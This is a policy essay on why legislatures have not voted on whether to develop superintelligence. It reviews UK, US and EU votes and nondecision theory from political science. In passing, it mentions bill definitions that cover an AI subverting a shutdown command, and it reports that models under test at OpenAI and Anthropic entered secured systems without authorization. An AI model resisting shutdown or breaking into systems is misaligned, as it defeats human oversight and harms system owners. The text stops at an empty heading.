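# Nondecisions, agenda control and the missing legislative vote on transformative AI

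## What legislatures have and have not voted on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and they usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Since 2024, legislatures in Europe and the United States have passed laws on how these companies must behave, argued over which level of government may regulate them, and begun to vote on the data centres the work requires. No legislature is known to have voted on whether anyone should build such systems at all.

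Political scientists have long studied issues that never come to a vote. Their explanations include agenda control, framing, business influence, and circumstances changing faster than the rules. One view is that frontier AI has "escaped" legislative choice through some mixture of these. Critics answer that few people asked for a vote, that inventors in a free society need no permission, that legislatures are gridlocked on most issues, or that the technical questions are too unsettled to vote on. All of these accounts depend on what legislatures did vote on and the exact question in each vote.

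### The terms

An AI system that could carry out most of a country's scientific research without human researchers would be a clear case of transformative AI. Frontier AI is a narrower and more practical term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* applies it to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic, its developer, at first made available only to selected technology companies.

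Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains rather than just one. Lord Tarassenko pointed out in the House of Lords in January 2026 that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for working out how proteins fold, is already superhuman at its one task.

Legislators have not settled on a wording for what a ban would cover. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary of the same bill under which a system need only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and reports that the ban would also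 cover dangerous capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds the capacity to enter secured systems without authorization, which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Depending on the wording, legislators could therefore be voting on a machine that nobody has built or on something close to today's models.

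The development question is whether transformative AI should be pursued at all, including whether anyone in a country may build a superintelligent system. How companies may build and sell transformative AI is a separate question, which covers rules such as a requirement to publish a safety plan before releasing a model.

The public agenda consists of the issues that people and the media regard as matters for government. AI was on the public agenda in the United States by November 2026, when 56% of voters in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The formal agenda consists of the items that a legislature has scheduled for a hearing, a vote or a markup (the session in which a committee amends a bill). In UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026), the Commons calendar for 8 September lists "Artificial superintelligence"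 between a ministerial statement on online safety and a motion on the Health Bill, so superintelligence was on the formal agenda of the Commons, though only for a few minutes.

### What would count as a vote on the development question

A vote on the development question is a recorded vote on a measure to authorize the building of transformative AI, to forbid it, to pause it, or to make it a national goal. A parliament that resolved to build superintelligence as fast as possible would have answered the question as fully as one that banned it. "Recorded" means that the legislature publishes how its members voted, so that voters can hold them accountable.

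One such measure is a British bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel took to the Commons in September 2026. The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system, or to recklessly risk developing one. Individuals could receive up to life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Someone who set out to develop such a system could not use its intended benefits or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence. A careful developer with good purposes would therefore commit the same offence as a careless one, which separates the bill from ordinary regulation.

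Four kinds of vote fall outside the test. Votes on conduct rules govern how a developer builds or sells AI. Preemption votes settle which level of government may make the rules. Siting votes determine where data centres go and who pays for their electricity. Funding votes are the hardest to exclude, because public money for AI research helps bring about transformative AI. But a member who votes for a budget also votes for many other things, and the budget would usually pass or fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

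The European Parliament's vote on the EU's AI Act did not decide whether companies could build AGI. If Parliament had rejected the Act, developers would have had fewer duties and the same freedom to pursue AGI. A member who wanted nobody to build it could not express that position in the vote. A legislature that regulates powerful models may have consented to them in the sense that the law permits what it does not forbid, but its members were not given a vote on forbidding them.

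Some cases are hard to classify. A safety rule that no developer could satisfy would amount to a ban. Emergency powers are less clear. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A vote on this bill would fall just short of the test, because an official could stop a particular model but the pursuit of more capable ones would stay lawful by default. A bill that halted a whole class of systems until Congress or an agency had set terms for them would pass the test.

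The test requires something that legislatures have done before. In the Lords in January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee on human fertilisation proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep one alive for only two days. Parliament wrote that limit into law in 1990, well before research reached it.

### The record

Searches of the UK Parliament's proceedings, and of general news coverage up to early December 2026, found no vote on the development question. The check of individual Commons decisions used TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) and covered only mid-April to 15 September 2026. The searches did not cover European Parliament resolutions, Canada's Parliament, or American state legislatures and city councils, any of which may have passed a motion on superintelligence or on a pause.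 A binding vote in a national parliament would very probably have made the news, but a council resolution might well not have.

The table lists the main votes on AI from these years and the two occasions in the UK Parliament that came closest to the question.

| Date | Body | Measure | Result | Question actually put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | European Parliament | AI Act | Adopted, 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions | Which uses of AI to ban, and what duties to place on the providers of other systems |
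| June 2025 | New York State Legislature | RAISE Act | Passed; governor signed in December 2025 | Whether large frontier developers must plan for safety and report incidents |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate | Amendment to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Agreed, 99 to 1 | Whether states may go on regulating AI |
| September 2025 | California State Legislature | SB 53 | Passed; governor signed on 29 September 2025 | Whether frontier developers must publish safety information and report incidents |
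| December 2025 | US Congress | Defence authorization for 2026, with a provision on AGI | Enacted | Whether the Pentagon should study and prepare for AGI |
| 29 January 2026 | UK House of Lords | Question for Short Debate on a moratorium | Minister replied; no vote | What plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence |
| 8 September 2026 | UK House of Commons | Motion for leave to introduce the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Leave given | Whether a member may introduce a bill to ban superintelligence |
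| 9 November 2026 | US Senate | Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, procedural vote | Advanced, 73 to 25 | Whether to proceed with a bill on permitting and data-centre electricity costs |

The AI Act's outright prohibitions apply to practices such as social scoring. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, mitigate their risks and report incidents, but providers that meet these requirements may train models of any size.

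The American state laws work in much the same way. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also write and publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers. The text that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That is about as close as a conduct rule gets to the question of development, but it was still a condition on the release of one model at a time. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns the conduct of frontier developers, so it falls on the same side of the test whatever the margin of any vote on it.

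The defence provision deserves closer attention than the other votes in Congress because it explicitly mentions AGI. It set up a steering committee in the Pentagon to study AGI and other AI more advanced than any that now exists, and to develop a policy for adopting and governing it. The provision is more naturally read as contingency planning than as tacit endorsement, since a defence ministry prepares for many things that its legislature has not chosen to bring about, and the section was a very small part of a very large bill.

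The most recent vote in the table concerned infrastructure. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would change federal permitting and direct the federal energy regulator to protect ratepayers from the costs of data centres. The Senate's vote on 9 November only advanced the bill to amendments, and it still needed a vote on final passage. A few days earlier, voters in many localities had decided on data centres directly. Crowell & Moring count over 40 restrictive ballot measures that passed, whereas Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives about 33 out of roughly 45. These were decisions about siting, which Landes attributes mainly to worries over utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The two companion versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would put the question of development directly to Congress, were still in committee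 that month. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a rewriting of the FRONTIER Act and a push for chip-export controls in the next defence bill, but no vote on a ban or a pause.

### Debates and motions in the UK Parliament

British parliamentarians have raised the question more than once, mostly through procedures that end with a minister's answer. On 12 November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, wrote in reply to a peer that the possibility of developing AGI and superintelligence should be taken seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A month later MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the Commons, where the opening speaker thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for their help (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Fairfax obtained a short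 debate in the Lords on 8 January 2026 and said the country had perhaps five years to act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive, and the whip who answered said that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The debate of 29 January 2026 came closest to the development question, because Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium. A Question for Short Debate contains no motion, so peers could not vote, and most speakers had four minutes. Members still took sides on the substance, as the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2026) shows. Lord Hunt argued that the companies had made a race to superintelligence their explicit goal and that states had managed arms treaties in worse times. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium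 with binding international regulation "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford thought it the only safe way forward until developers could build in wisdom and a reliable means of shutdown.

The opponents objected to different things. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara objected to the aim itself and hoped to hear that the government had no plan to suppress such systems, arguing that inquiry is part of human nature. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable and preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on regulating general AI. Baroness Neville-Jones would have welcomed a moratorium but saw no prospect of one while President Trump was in office. Lord Markham worried about a moratorium that bound only one side, because superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme and North Korea might develop it first. Baroness Lloyd, closing for the government, restated its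 policy of regulating most AI at the point of use and declined to speculate about further legislation. She described what the government was doing to make AI secure and controllable but did not address whether anyone should build superintelligence.

The Commons came nearer to a decision on 8 September 2026. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, under which a backbencher makes a short speech asking for leave to bring in a bill, one opponent may reply, and the House then decides whether to grant it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that he told MPs that no company, government or individual knew how to keep superintelligent AI under control. TheyWorkForYou lists the motion among that day's decisions, and Sobel introduced the bill, so the House must have given leave.

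It is doubtful how much support for the ban this leave shows. The House often grants leave without a division, in which members are counted for and against. TheyWorkForYou (2026) shows that a motion on a freedom-of-information bill was approved without a vote in July, and explains that such agreements may be unanimous or may go unopposed because the outcome is predetermined. Pinsent Masons give no voting figures for Sobel's motion. A division would have settled only whether he could present his bill, and an MP who disliked the ban could still have thought the bill worth printing. The motion is the closest case in the record, but it was not a vote on the ban itself.

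A separate proposal from Sobel and ControlAI would have given ministers a "kill switch", a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and 11 MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that it could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. On 16 June the Commons took decisions on one amendment and two new clauses to that bill, which TheyWorkForYou identifies only by number. A vote on the kill switch would in any case have been about an emergency power. Members of the Lords later proposed similar powers, but the government rejected them because the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

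On the day of Sobel's speech, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Without government time, a bill of this kind depends on the few Fridays set aside for private members' bills, and a single objection can stop it if the House does not reach it for debate. The second reading, at which MPs would have voted on the principle of a ban, was due on 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further, and no account of a vote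 on that day has been found.

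## What a nondecision is and how one can be shown

Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence may never reach a vote on its principle, but the same is true of most bills that backbench MPs introduce. The absence of a vote is therefore weak evidence that anyone kept the question from Parliament. Political scientists use the word nondecision more narrowly, to mean the suppression or deflection of a demand before it reaches the point of decision. The concept came out of a dispute in the 1950s and 1960s over who ran American cities, which also produced most of the tests that apply to AI.

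### Power in New Haven

The sociologists Floyd Hunter and C. Wright Mills argued in the 1950s that small elites dominated American cities and the country. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that neither had examined actual decisions. As Lukes recounts in *Power* (2005), Dahl thought one could test for a ruling elite only by identifying a well-defined group, finding important decisions on which it wanted something different from everyone else, and checking whether it regularly won.

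Dahl tried a version of this in New Haven, Connecticut, for his book *Who Governs?* (1961). He chose decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had initiated the winning proposal, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals had failed. He added up the successes and treated the people with the largest share as the most influential. Different people won in different areas, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Researchers who worked this way became known as pluralists.

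A count like Dahl's can include only the proposals that somebody made. E. E. Schattschneider, another political scientist, had written in 1960 that "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." He called this the mobilization of bias, and he thought it happened in every political organization. For instance, a legislature that sends all its farm bills to a committee of members from farming districts will hear a lot about crop prices and little about the price of bread, even if no member tries to silence shoppers.

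In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) used Schattschneider's idea to criticize the pluralists. They accepted that people exercise power when they win open contests, but argued that people also exercise it by sustaining values and procedures that keep an awkward issue out of public view. This second face of power is hard to see, and they added that when it succeeds completely, nobody can trace it to a decision on any specific issue.

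An example from New Haven shows how hard it is to prove a nondecision. The mayor, Richard Lee, had a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to support his redevelopment programme. The commission did not veto his proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might instead have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, answered from his own observation of Lee and his lieutenants. He wrote that Dahl had much more evidence than the missing vetoes, and that by the early 1960s the commission had a reputation in the city for being under the mayor's control. He also pointed out that, by one 1966 measure of federal renewal grants, New Haven had about $790 per resident, against an average of about $54 for all cities. If the commission was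 restraining Lee, it was therefore not very effective. The absence of vetoes was consistent with both accounts, and only evidence from outside the voting record could distinguish them.

### The definition and its four forms

Bachrach and Baratz changed their definition over time. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they described nondecision-making as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. They thought the mobilization of bias could by itself stop a grievance from becoming an issue, even if no one made a decision about it.

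In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz tightened the definition of a nondecision to a decision that stifles an open or latent challenge to the values or interests of the person making it. Lukes explains the change as an answer to critics who complained that nobody can verify a non-event. If a nondecision is something a person does, researchers can look for it. But Bachrach and Baratz did not fully follow this through, since they also wrote that a dominant group may be unaware of its challengers, and that simply supporting the established political process tends to protect the group's position.

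Opponents of a demand can stop people from voicing it, keep it covert, or block it before it reaches the people who decide. *Power and Poverty* adds that they can weaken it later, while officials are carrying out a decision. This last possibility doesn't apply to the development question, because there has been no vote for officials to carry out.

The book lists four forms of nondecision. The crudest is force, such as beating or jailing the people who raise the demand. A second is to threaten them with some loss or co-opt them with a job or a seat on a committee. In Baltimore, where Bachrach and Baratz studied the politics of race and poverty, the mayor and business leaders deflected the demands of black residents partly through appointments and task forces. A third is to invoke an existing norm or procedure, for example by calling a demand unpatriotic or sending it away for further study.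 The Commons rule that lets a single objection stop a private member's bill is a procedure of this kind. Finally, opponents can change the rules to create a new barrier, as the Commons would if it began to require a hundred sponsors for any bill on technology.

### Other reasons for an empty agenda

Suppose a dairy's lorries drive through a small town at four every morning, and the town council has no rule against it. Several different histories could explain why there is no rule.

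If the council debated a ban and voted six to three against it, it made a decision not to act. The residents who wanted the ban lost, but they got an answer and know which councillors to blame. The residents may instead have handed in a petition to the council's chair, who sells milk to the dairy. If he sent it to a traffic working group that he never convened, that was a nondecision, because the petition never came before the councillors who could have acted on it.

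Or perhaps one councillor drafted a ban but never proposed it, because she expected the dairy to move its jobs elsewhere if it passed. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction. The dairy made no threat and may not know the draft exists. Inattention is another possible explanation. The lorries wake people up, but the councillors live on the far side of town and have spent the year on flood repairs, and nobody has thought to write to them.

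In the last version, the dairy has paid for the school and the local newspaper for forty years, and both have taught the townspeople to hear the lorries as the sound of a prosperous place. Nobody minds being woken. This is what Lukes calls the third dimension of power, in which the powerful prevent the grievance itself by shaping what people want. (In his scheme, open contests are the first dimension and nondecisions are the second.)

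The anticipated reaction is the hardest of these to distinguish from a nondecision, and Bachrach and Baratz did not always distinguish them. They discussed Springdale, a small American town that two sociologists had studied, where school administrators had grievances but did not voice them. The administrators knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professional people. Bachrach and Baratz counted their silence as a product of nondecision-making because the town's leaders sustained the conditions that made it prudent. It still seems better to separate the two, since in the dairy example the only person who suppressed the draft was the councillor who wrote it.

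Anticipated reactions are also a poor guide to who holds power. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which most of the leading business figures favoured a law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to back it in public, and the measure failed. He also notes that Springdale's village board sometimes acted because it feared that its critics would run a rival slate of candidates. People can also be mistaken about the reaction they fear. Bachrach and Baratz describe someone who grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants and later learns that he misread that person. The dairy might have been content to start its lorries at seven. Similarly, a legislator who avoids the question of superintelligence for fear of the AI companies may be right or wrong about their intentions, and it would take investigation to find out which.

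Bachrach and Baratz held that where nobody has a grievance, open or hidden, a researcher must presume that people agree with the existing arrangement. Lukes objected that the most effective use of power is to stop conflict from arising at all. But any observer who dislikes what people want could then claim that somebody has manipulated them. Lukes therefore required the researcher to justify the counterfactual claim that people would have thought or acted differently without the exercise of power, and to identify the mechanism that prevented them from doing so.

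Lukes also requires that the powerful could have acted differently and could have found out what effects they were having. He says cigarette companies did not exercise this kind of power over smokers' health before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. To find evidence of what people would have done if power had not been exercised over them, he suggests watching what they do when control loosens or a way out appears. Many of India's Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, religions that promised equality, which casts doubt on the idea that they had freely accepted the caste system. Lukes concedes that such evidence is never conclusive. Anyone who makes a similar claim about senators who learn about AI mainly from its developers takes on the same burden of proof.

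### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson tried to meet this burden in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), a book that Lukes describes at length. Crenson wanted to know why some American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that differences in the cities' pollution levels or social make-up did not fully explain this. He then compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962.

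Crenson found that Gary and East Chicago differed mainly in who owned their mills. US Steel had built Gary, and the town owed its prosperity to the company. East Chicago had several steel companies. It also had no strong party organization when it passed its ordinance, while Gary had one throughout.

US Steel did very little in public during those thirteen years. At first nobody in Gary raised the issue, because people expected the company to object. Later some residents raised it and got nowhere. One activist recalled that the company's executives would nod sympathetically and agree that air pollution was terrible, but never took a position. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government was threatening to step in, and even then US Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on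 it. Crenson concluded that the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to suppress the issue.

Two towns could differ in many ways that have nothing to do with steel, so Crenson tested the idea on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, or where industry stayed silent about it. A strong party organization generally hurt the issue's chances too. American party machines dealt in specific favours, and few people will trade a vote for clean air, which everyone shares. But where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Crenson attributed this to the party wanting to bargain for industry's influence.

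He also found that issues can crowd each other out. Where business and industrial development was a local concern, people tended to ignore dirty air. This finding counted against the pluralists' assumption that political issues rise and fall independently.

Lukes thinks Crenson met both conditions. The counterfactual is easy to accept, because people would rather not breathe poison, and East Chicago shows what a similar town did with no dominant company. The mechanism was the company's reputation and its refusal to engage. But Lukes assumes that residents would not have lost their jobs if the air had been made cleaner. In a town that depended on one employer, many people may have believed that they would. If so, some of Gary's silence was a choice to protect wages, and a sensible one given what residents knew.

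The two towns differed in their parties as well as their employers, so the comparison cannot by itself show which difference mattered. The wider survey relied on what local leaders told interviewers, and a leader who had watched the pollution issue fail might have described industry as powerful for that reason. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that the 51 cities had become "little more than statistical artifacts". Even so, comparing similar places with and without a suspected obstacle gives stronger evidence than any close study of a single place where an issue was not raised.

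A similar but rough comparison is possible for AI. If legislatures had not voted on the development question mainly because of the big developers' reputation, countries without such a developer should have voted sooner. None is known to have done so. This is only weak evidence against a simple version of the theory, because a parliament with no frontier company under its jurisdiction also has less reason to hold a vote that would not stop any developer.

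### The dispute over evidence

Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, raised the basic objection in 1963. Infinitely many things might have happened in place of any event, so a researcher who studies non-events has to say which of them matter. As Lukes quotes him, Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get, but not outcomes that an outsider had picked without regard to what the residents wanted or did.

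Wolfinger went further and thought the concept useless for fieldwork. He argued that it made unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were difficult or impossible to gather, and that researchers could not determine who held power even from the data they could gather. He also saw a problem with any theory of how people would behave if nobody interfered with them. If people behave differently, the researcher cannot tell whether someone has exercised power or the theory is wrong.

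His most damaging criticism was of the 1970 definition. He observed that if a nondecision is any decision that thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker, the decision-maker makes one every time he wins. He used the examples from Baltimore to show how broad the term had become. Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also counted the main business association's warm support for racial integration, on the ground that it deepened a split between middle-class and militant black residents. Under so broad a definition, almost anything the association did would probably have counted.

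Debnam instead argued that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control by particular people with bias spread through a whole system. The chair who buries the dairy petition is exercising covert control. A rule that the council meets only on weekday mornings is a diffuse bias, which makes it harder for anyone with a job to take part, whatever they want from the council. Debnam noted that such a bias may not discriminate between people and can work against the decision-makers themselves. He also thought that ordinary analysis of decisions could handle whatever was useful in the idea of nondecisions.

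In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) accused Debnam of contradicting himself by saying both that the techniques of decision analysis could detect nondecisions and that nondecisions are non-events nobody can observe. They were right that these claims are incompatible. Their 1963 answer on observation was also reasonable. They granted that a nondecision is invisible, but said that a researcher can see the grievance and the rules and values that bear on it, and so can study how they interact. But in the 1975 reply they also made a concession to Crenson and Lukes, saying they suspected that their own idea of an interest, which depended on what people consciously want, was too narrow for cases where nobody dissents.

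That concession broadens the concept where the critics already found it too broad. For AI, it is safer to narrow it by accepting most of what the critics asked for. Polsby's condition is fair, and it is not hard to meet when people have asked for a vote. Wolfinger's objection disappears if the term covers only demands that never got a decision, because winning an open vote then doesn't count as a nondecision. Debnam's distinction between covert control and diffuse bias is worth keeping because the two call for different evidence and different remedies. An investigator can look for the person behind covert control, but a diffuse bias may have no living author.

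### The AI thesis as an argument

People who say that frontier AI escaped legislative choice usually tell it as a story, in which the companies raced ahead while politicians looked elsewhere. A story of this kind is difficult to test. The claim is clearer as an argument with four premises:

1. There was a demand for a legislature to decide the development question.
2. Rules or actors kept that demand from the point of decision.
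3. Those actors, or the interests that the rules favour, gained from the absence of a vote.
4. Without those rules or actors, a vote was likely.

If all four are true, the missing vote was a nondecision, which explains why it never took place. If only the first three are true, someone obstructed a demand that probably would not have led to a vote anyway.

In premise 1, a demand is a request that a legislature decide; general unease about AI is not enough. Bills, amendments and petitions would confirm the premise, as would surveys in which people say they want a ban, a pause or a vote. Sobel's bill and Lord Hunt's question about a moratorium show that some people in Britain were making such demands by 2026, but not how many. The dates matter because nobody can have suppressed in 2023 a demand that first appeared in 2026. If campaigners in the earlier years asked only for safety rules, the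 premise fails for those years, and anyone who still wanted to claim that power was exercised would have to rely on Lukes's third dimension, which is harder to prove.

To confirm premise 2, an investigator should be able to name the step at which the demand stopped. For example, a committee chair might have refused to schedule a hearing, or a member might say that she dropped a bill after a call from a donor. It would count against the premise if bills on superintelligence moved as fast as other bills from members of similar standing. That result would rule out special treatment of superintelligence bills, though there could still be a diffuse bias against both groups of bills.

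The British case shows why a claim of nondecision has to specify the legislature or other body it is about. Ministers publicly refused to support Sobel's ban, which was a decision by the government not to act. But a backbencher's bill rarely gets far without government time, so the refusal may also keep MPs from ever deciding, which would make it a nondecision for the Commons.

Premise 3 is the easiest to confirm but proves the least, because people often gain from events they did nothing to cause. A company trying to build superintelligence gains when nobody votes on whether to ban it, and so do its shareholders and anyone who hopes the technology will cure a disease. The premise is useful mainly because it can fail. A chair who lets every bill die is not protecting the AI industry in particular. The developers might also have done better with a vote, since a large majority against a ban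 would give them a public mandate they now lack. Evidence that they had wanted such a vote would count against the premise.

Premise 4 is the hardest to show. It requires that a vote was likely, whether or not a ban was. If the Commons had rejected Sobel's bill by 400 votes to 50, he would have lost, but there would have been no nondecision. Evidence for the premise would come from comparisons like Crenson's, between legislatures that faced a similar demand with and without a particular obstacle, or within one legislature before and after an obstacle was removed. Evidence against it would come from comparable bills that no industry opposes, such as a ban on something obscure. Most bills die without a vote, and if these bills reach one no more often than proposals to ban superintelligence, the special obstacles probably made little difference.

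Premise 4 is harder to test when two causes are each sufficient for the same result, a problem Lukes describes in general terms. Suppose that lobbying alone would have kept a bill from the floor, and that gridlock alone would have done so too. Removing only one of them would then change nothing. Lukes calls power in such a case "operative", because it was sufficient for the outcome, but not "effective", because it made no difference to it. Testing one obstacle at a time would therefore suggest that none of them mattered. The fair test is to ask what would have happened if all the obstacles had been absent, and to be cautious about how much of the result to attribute to any one of them.

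### Permission by default

A critic could accept everything so far and still think the inquiry misconceived, because in a liberal country people may do what the law does not forbid. A company that wants to train a more capable model needs no legislature's approval for the research itself, just as the inventors of the transistor and the search engine needed none. On this view, the absence of a vote on transformative AI needs no explanation because nearly every invention goes without one, and anyone who calls it a nondecision has assumed that a vote was due. This is close to Polsby's point about the infinity of non-events, since legislatures have not voted on whether to permit most of the things that people do.

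But permission by default is also a rule, and it determines who has to get the question onto the agenda. Under this rule, a developer can go ahead while the legislature does nothing, and an opponent has to find a sponsor, get a hearing, secure floor time and win a majority in each chamber. Under a licensing rule, the developer would have to obtain permission before starting. Inaction by the same legislature, with the same members and the same gridlock, would let the research continue under the first rule and stop it under the second. This fits what Bachrach and Baratz meant by rules of the game that consistently benefit some people at the expense of others.

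A liberal order also does not require the same default in every field. Democracies commonly make companies get approval before selling a new medicine or running a nuclear reactor, and British law requires a licence for research on human embryos. Legislators have chosen the default field by field, and they could choose it for AI.

The objection seems right about votes to authorize AI research but wrong about votes to ban it. A legislature that never voted to authorize the research has not avoided a decision, because the research did not need its authorization. But once members have asked it to consider a ban, the freedom to do what the law does not forbid cannot explain why it did not take up the proposal, because that freedom presupposes a body that can forbid things.

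The reply also proves less than it may appear to, because the default is much older than any AI company and protects bakers and chemists too. In Debnam's terms, it is a diffuse bias, not a sign of covert control. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that a mobilization of bias can benefit a clear majority, and this one may well do so. A general duty to seek permission would give officials power over what people may investigate, and established companies could use licences to keep out rivals.

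The default could become part of a nondecision if somebody used it against an actual demand. A minister who told campaigners that their bill deserved no debate because the research was already lawful would be invoking an existing norm to keep them from a decision. A company that worked to stop a licensing bill before its first hearing would be defending the default in a way an investigator could document. But where nobody has asked a legislature to change the rule, the critic is right, and the missing vote needs no further explanation.

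## Public and expert demand for a decision

The first large public demand to halt work on more capable AI was addressed to the companies developing it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The letter has 31,810 signatures. Its signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but they asked those leaders to act first and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

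The labs did not pause, so the letter, read literally, soon became a demand on governments. The demand was still vague and did not specify a bill or a legislature. The signatories were more specific about the conduct rules they wanted from policymakers, which included a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, and liability for harm. In October 2023 the institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published another letter, asking for three US policies under the heading of AI licensing.

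### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Fortune (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the early signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. One copy of the statement shows 71,390 signatures and another of the institute's pages shows 134,015, possibly because they date from different months.

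The signatories wanted different things. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The wording suits both men because it leaves open who would judge whether the two conditions had been met. A vote in a legislature would be one way to establish public buy-in, but a referendum might also do, and some people would accept opinion polls. The statement is not addressed to anyone, but only states can prohibit anything, so it was much closer than the 2023 letter to a demand for legislation.

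In a Senate floor speech on 25 February (Congressional Record, 2026), Bernie Sanders warned of mass unemployment and of humans losing control of the planet, and said it was long past time for Congress to begin a serious discussion. He promised a bill to ban new AI data centres, saying this would slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up". A national ban of this kind would address the question of whether to develop transformative AI much more directly than a local dispute over a site. But companies could still have pursued superintelligence in their existing data centres. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did not announce a bill to forbid superintelligence itself until September.

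Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in late July. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signers at 1,224 and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signers did not ask Congress to decide whether to use those tools.

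Some people were still taking their demands to the companies in September 2026. A letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urges the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Its signatories said this would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### What the polls found

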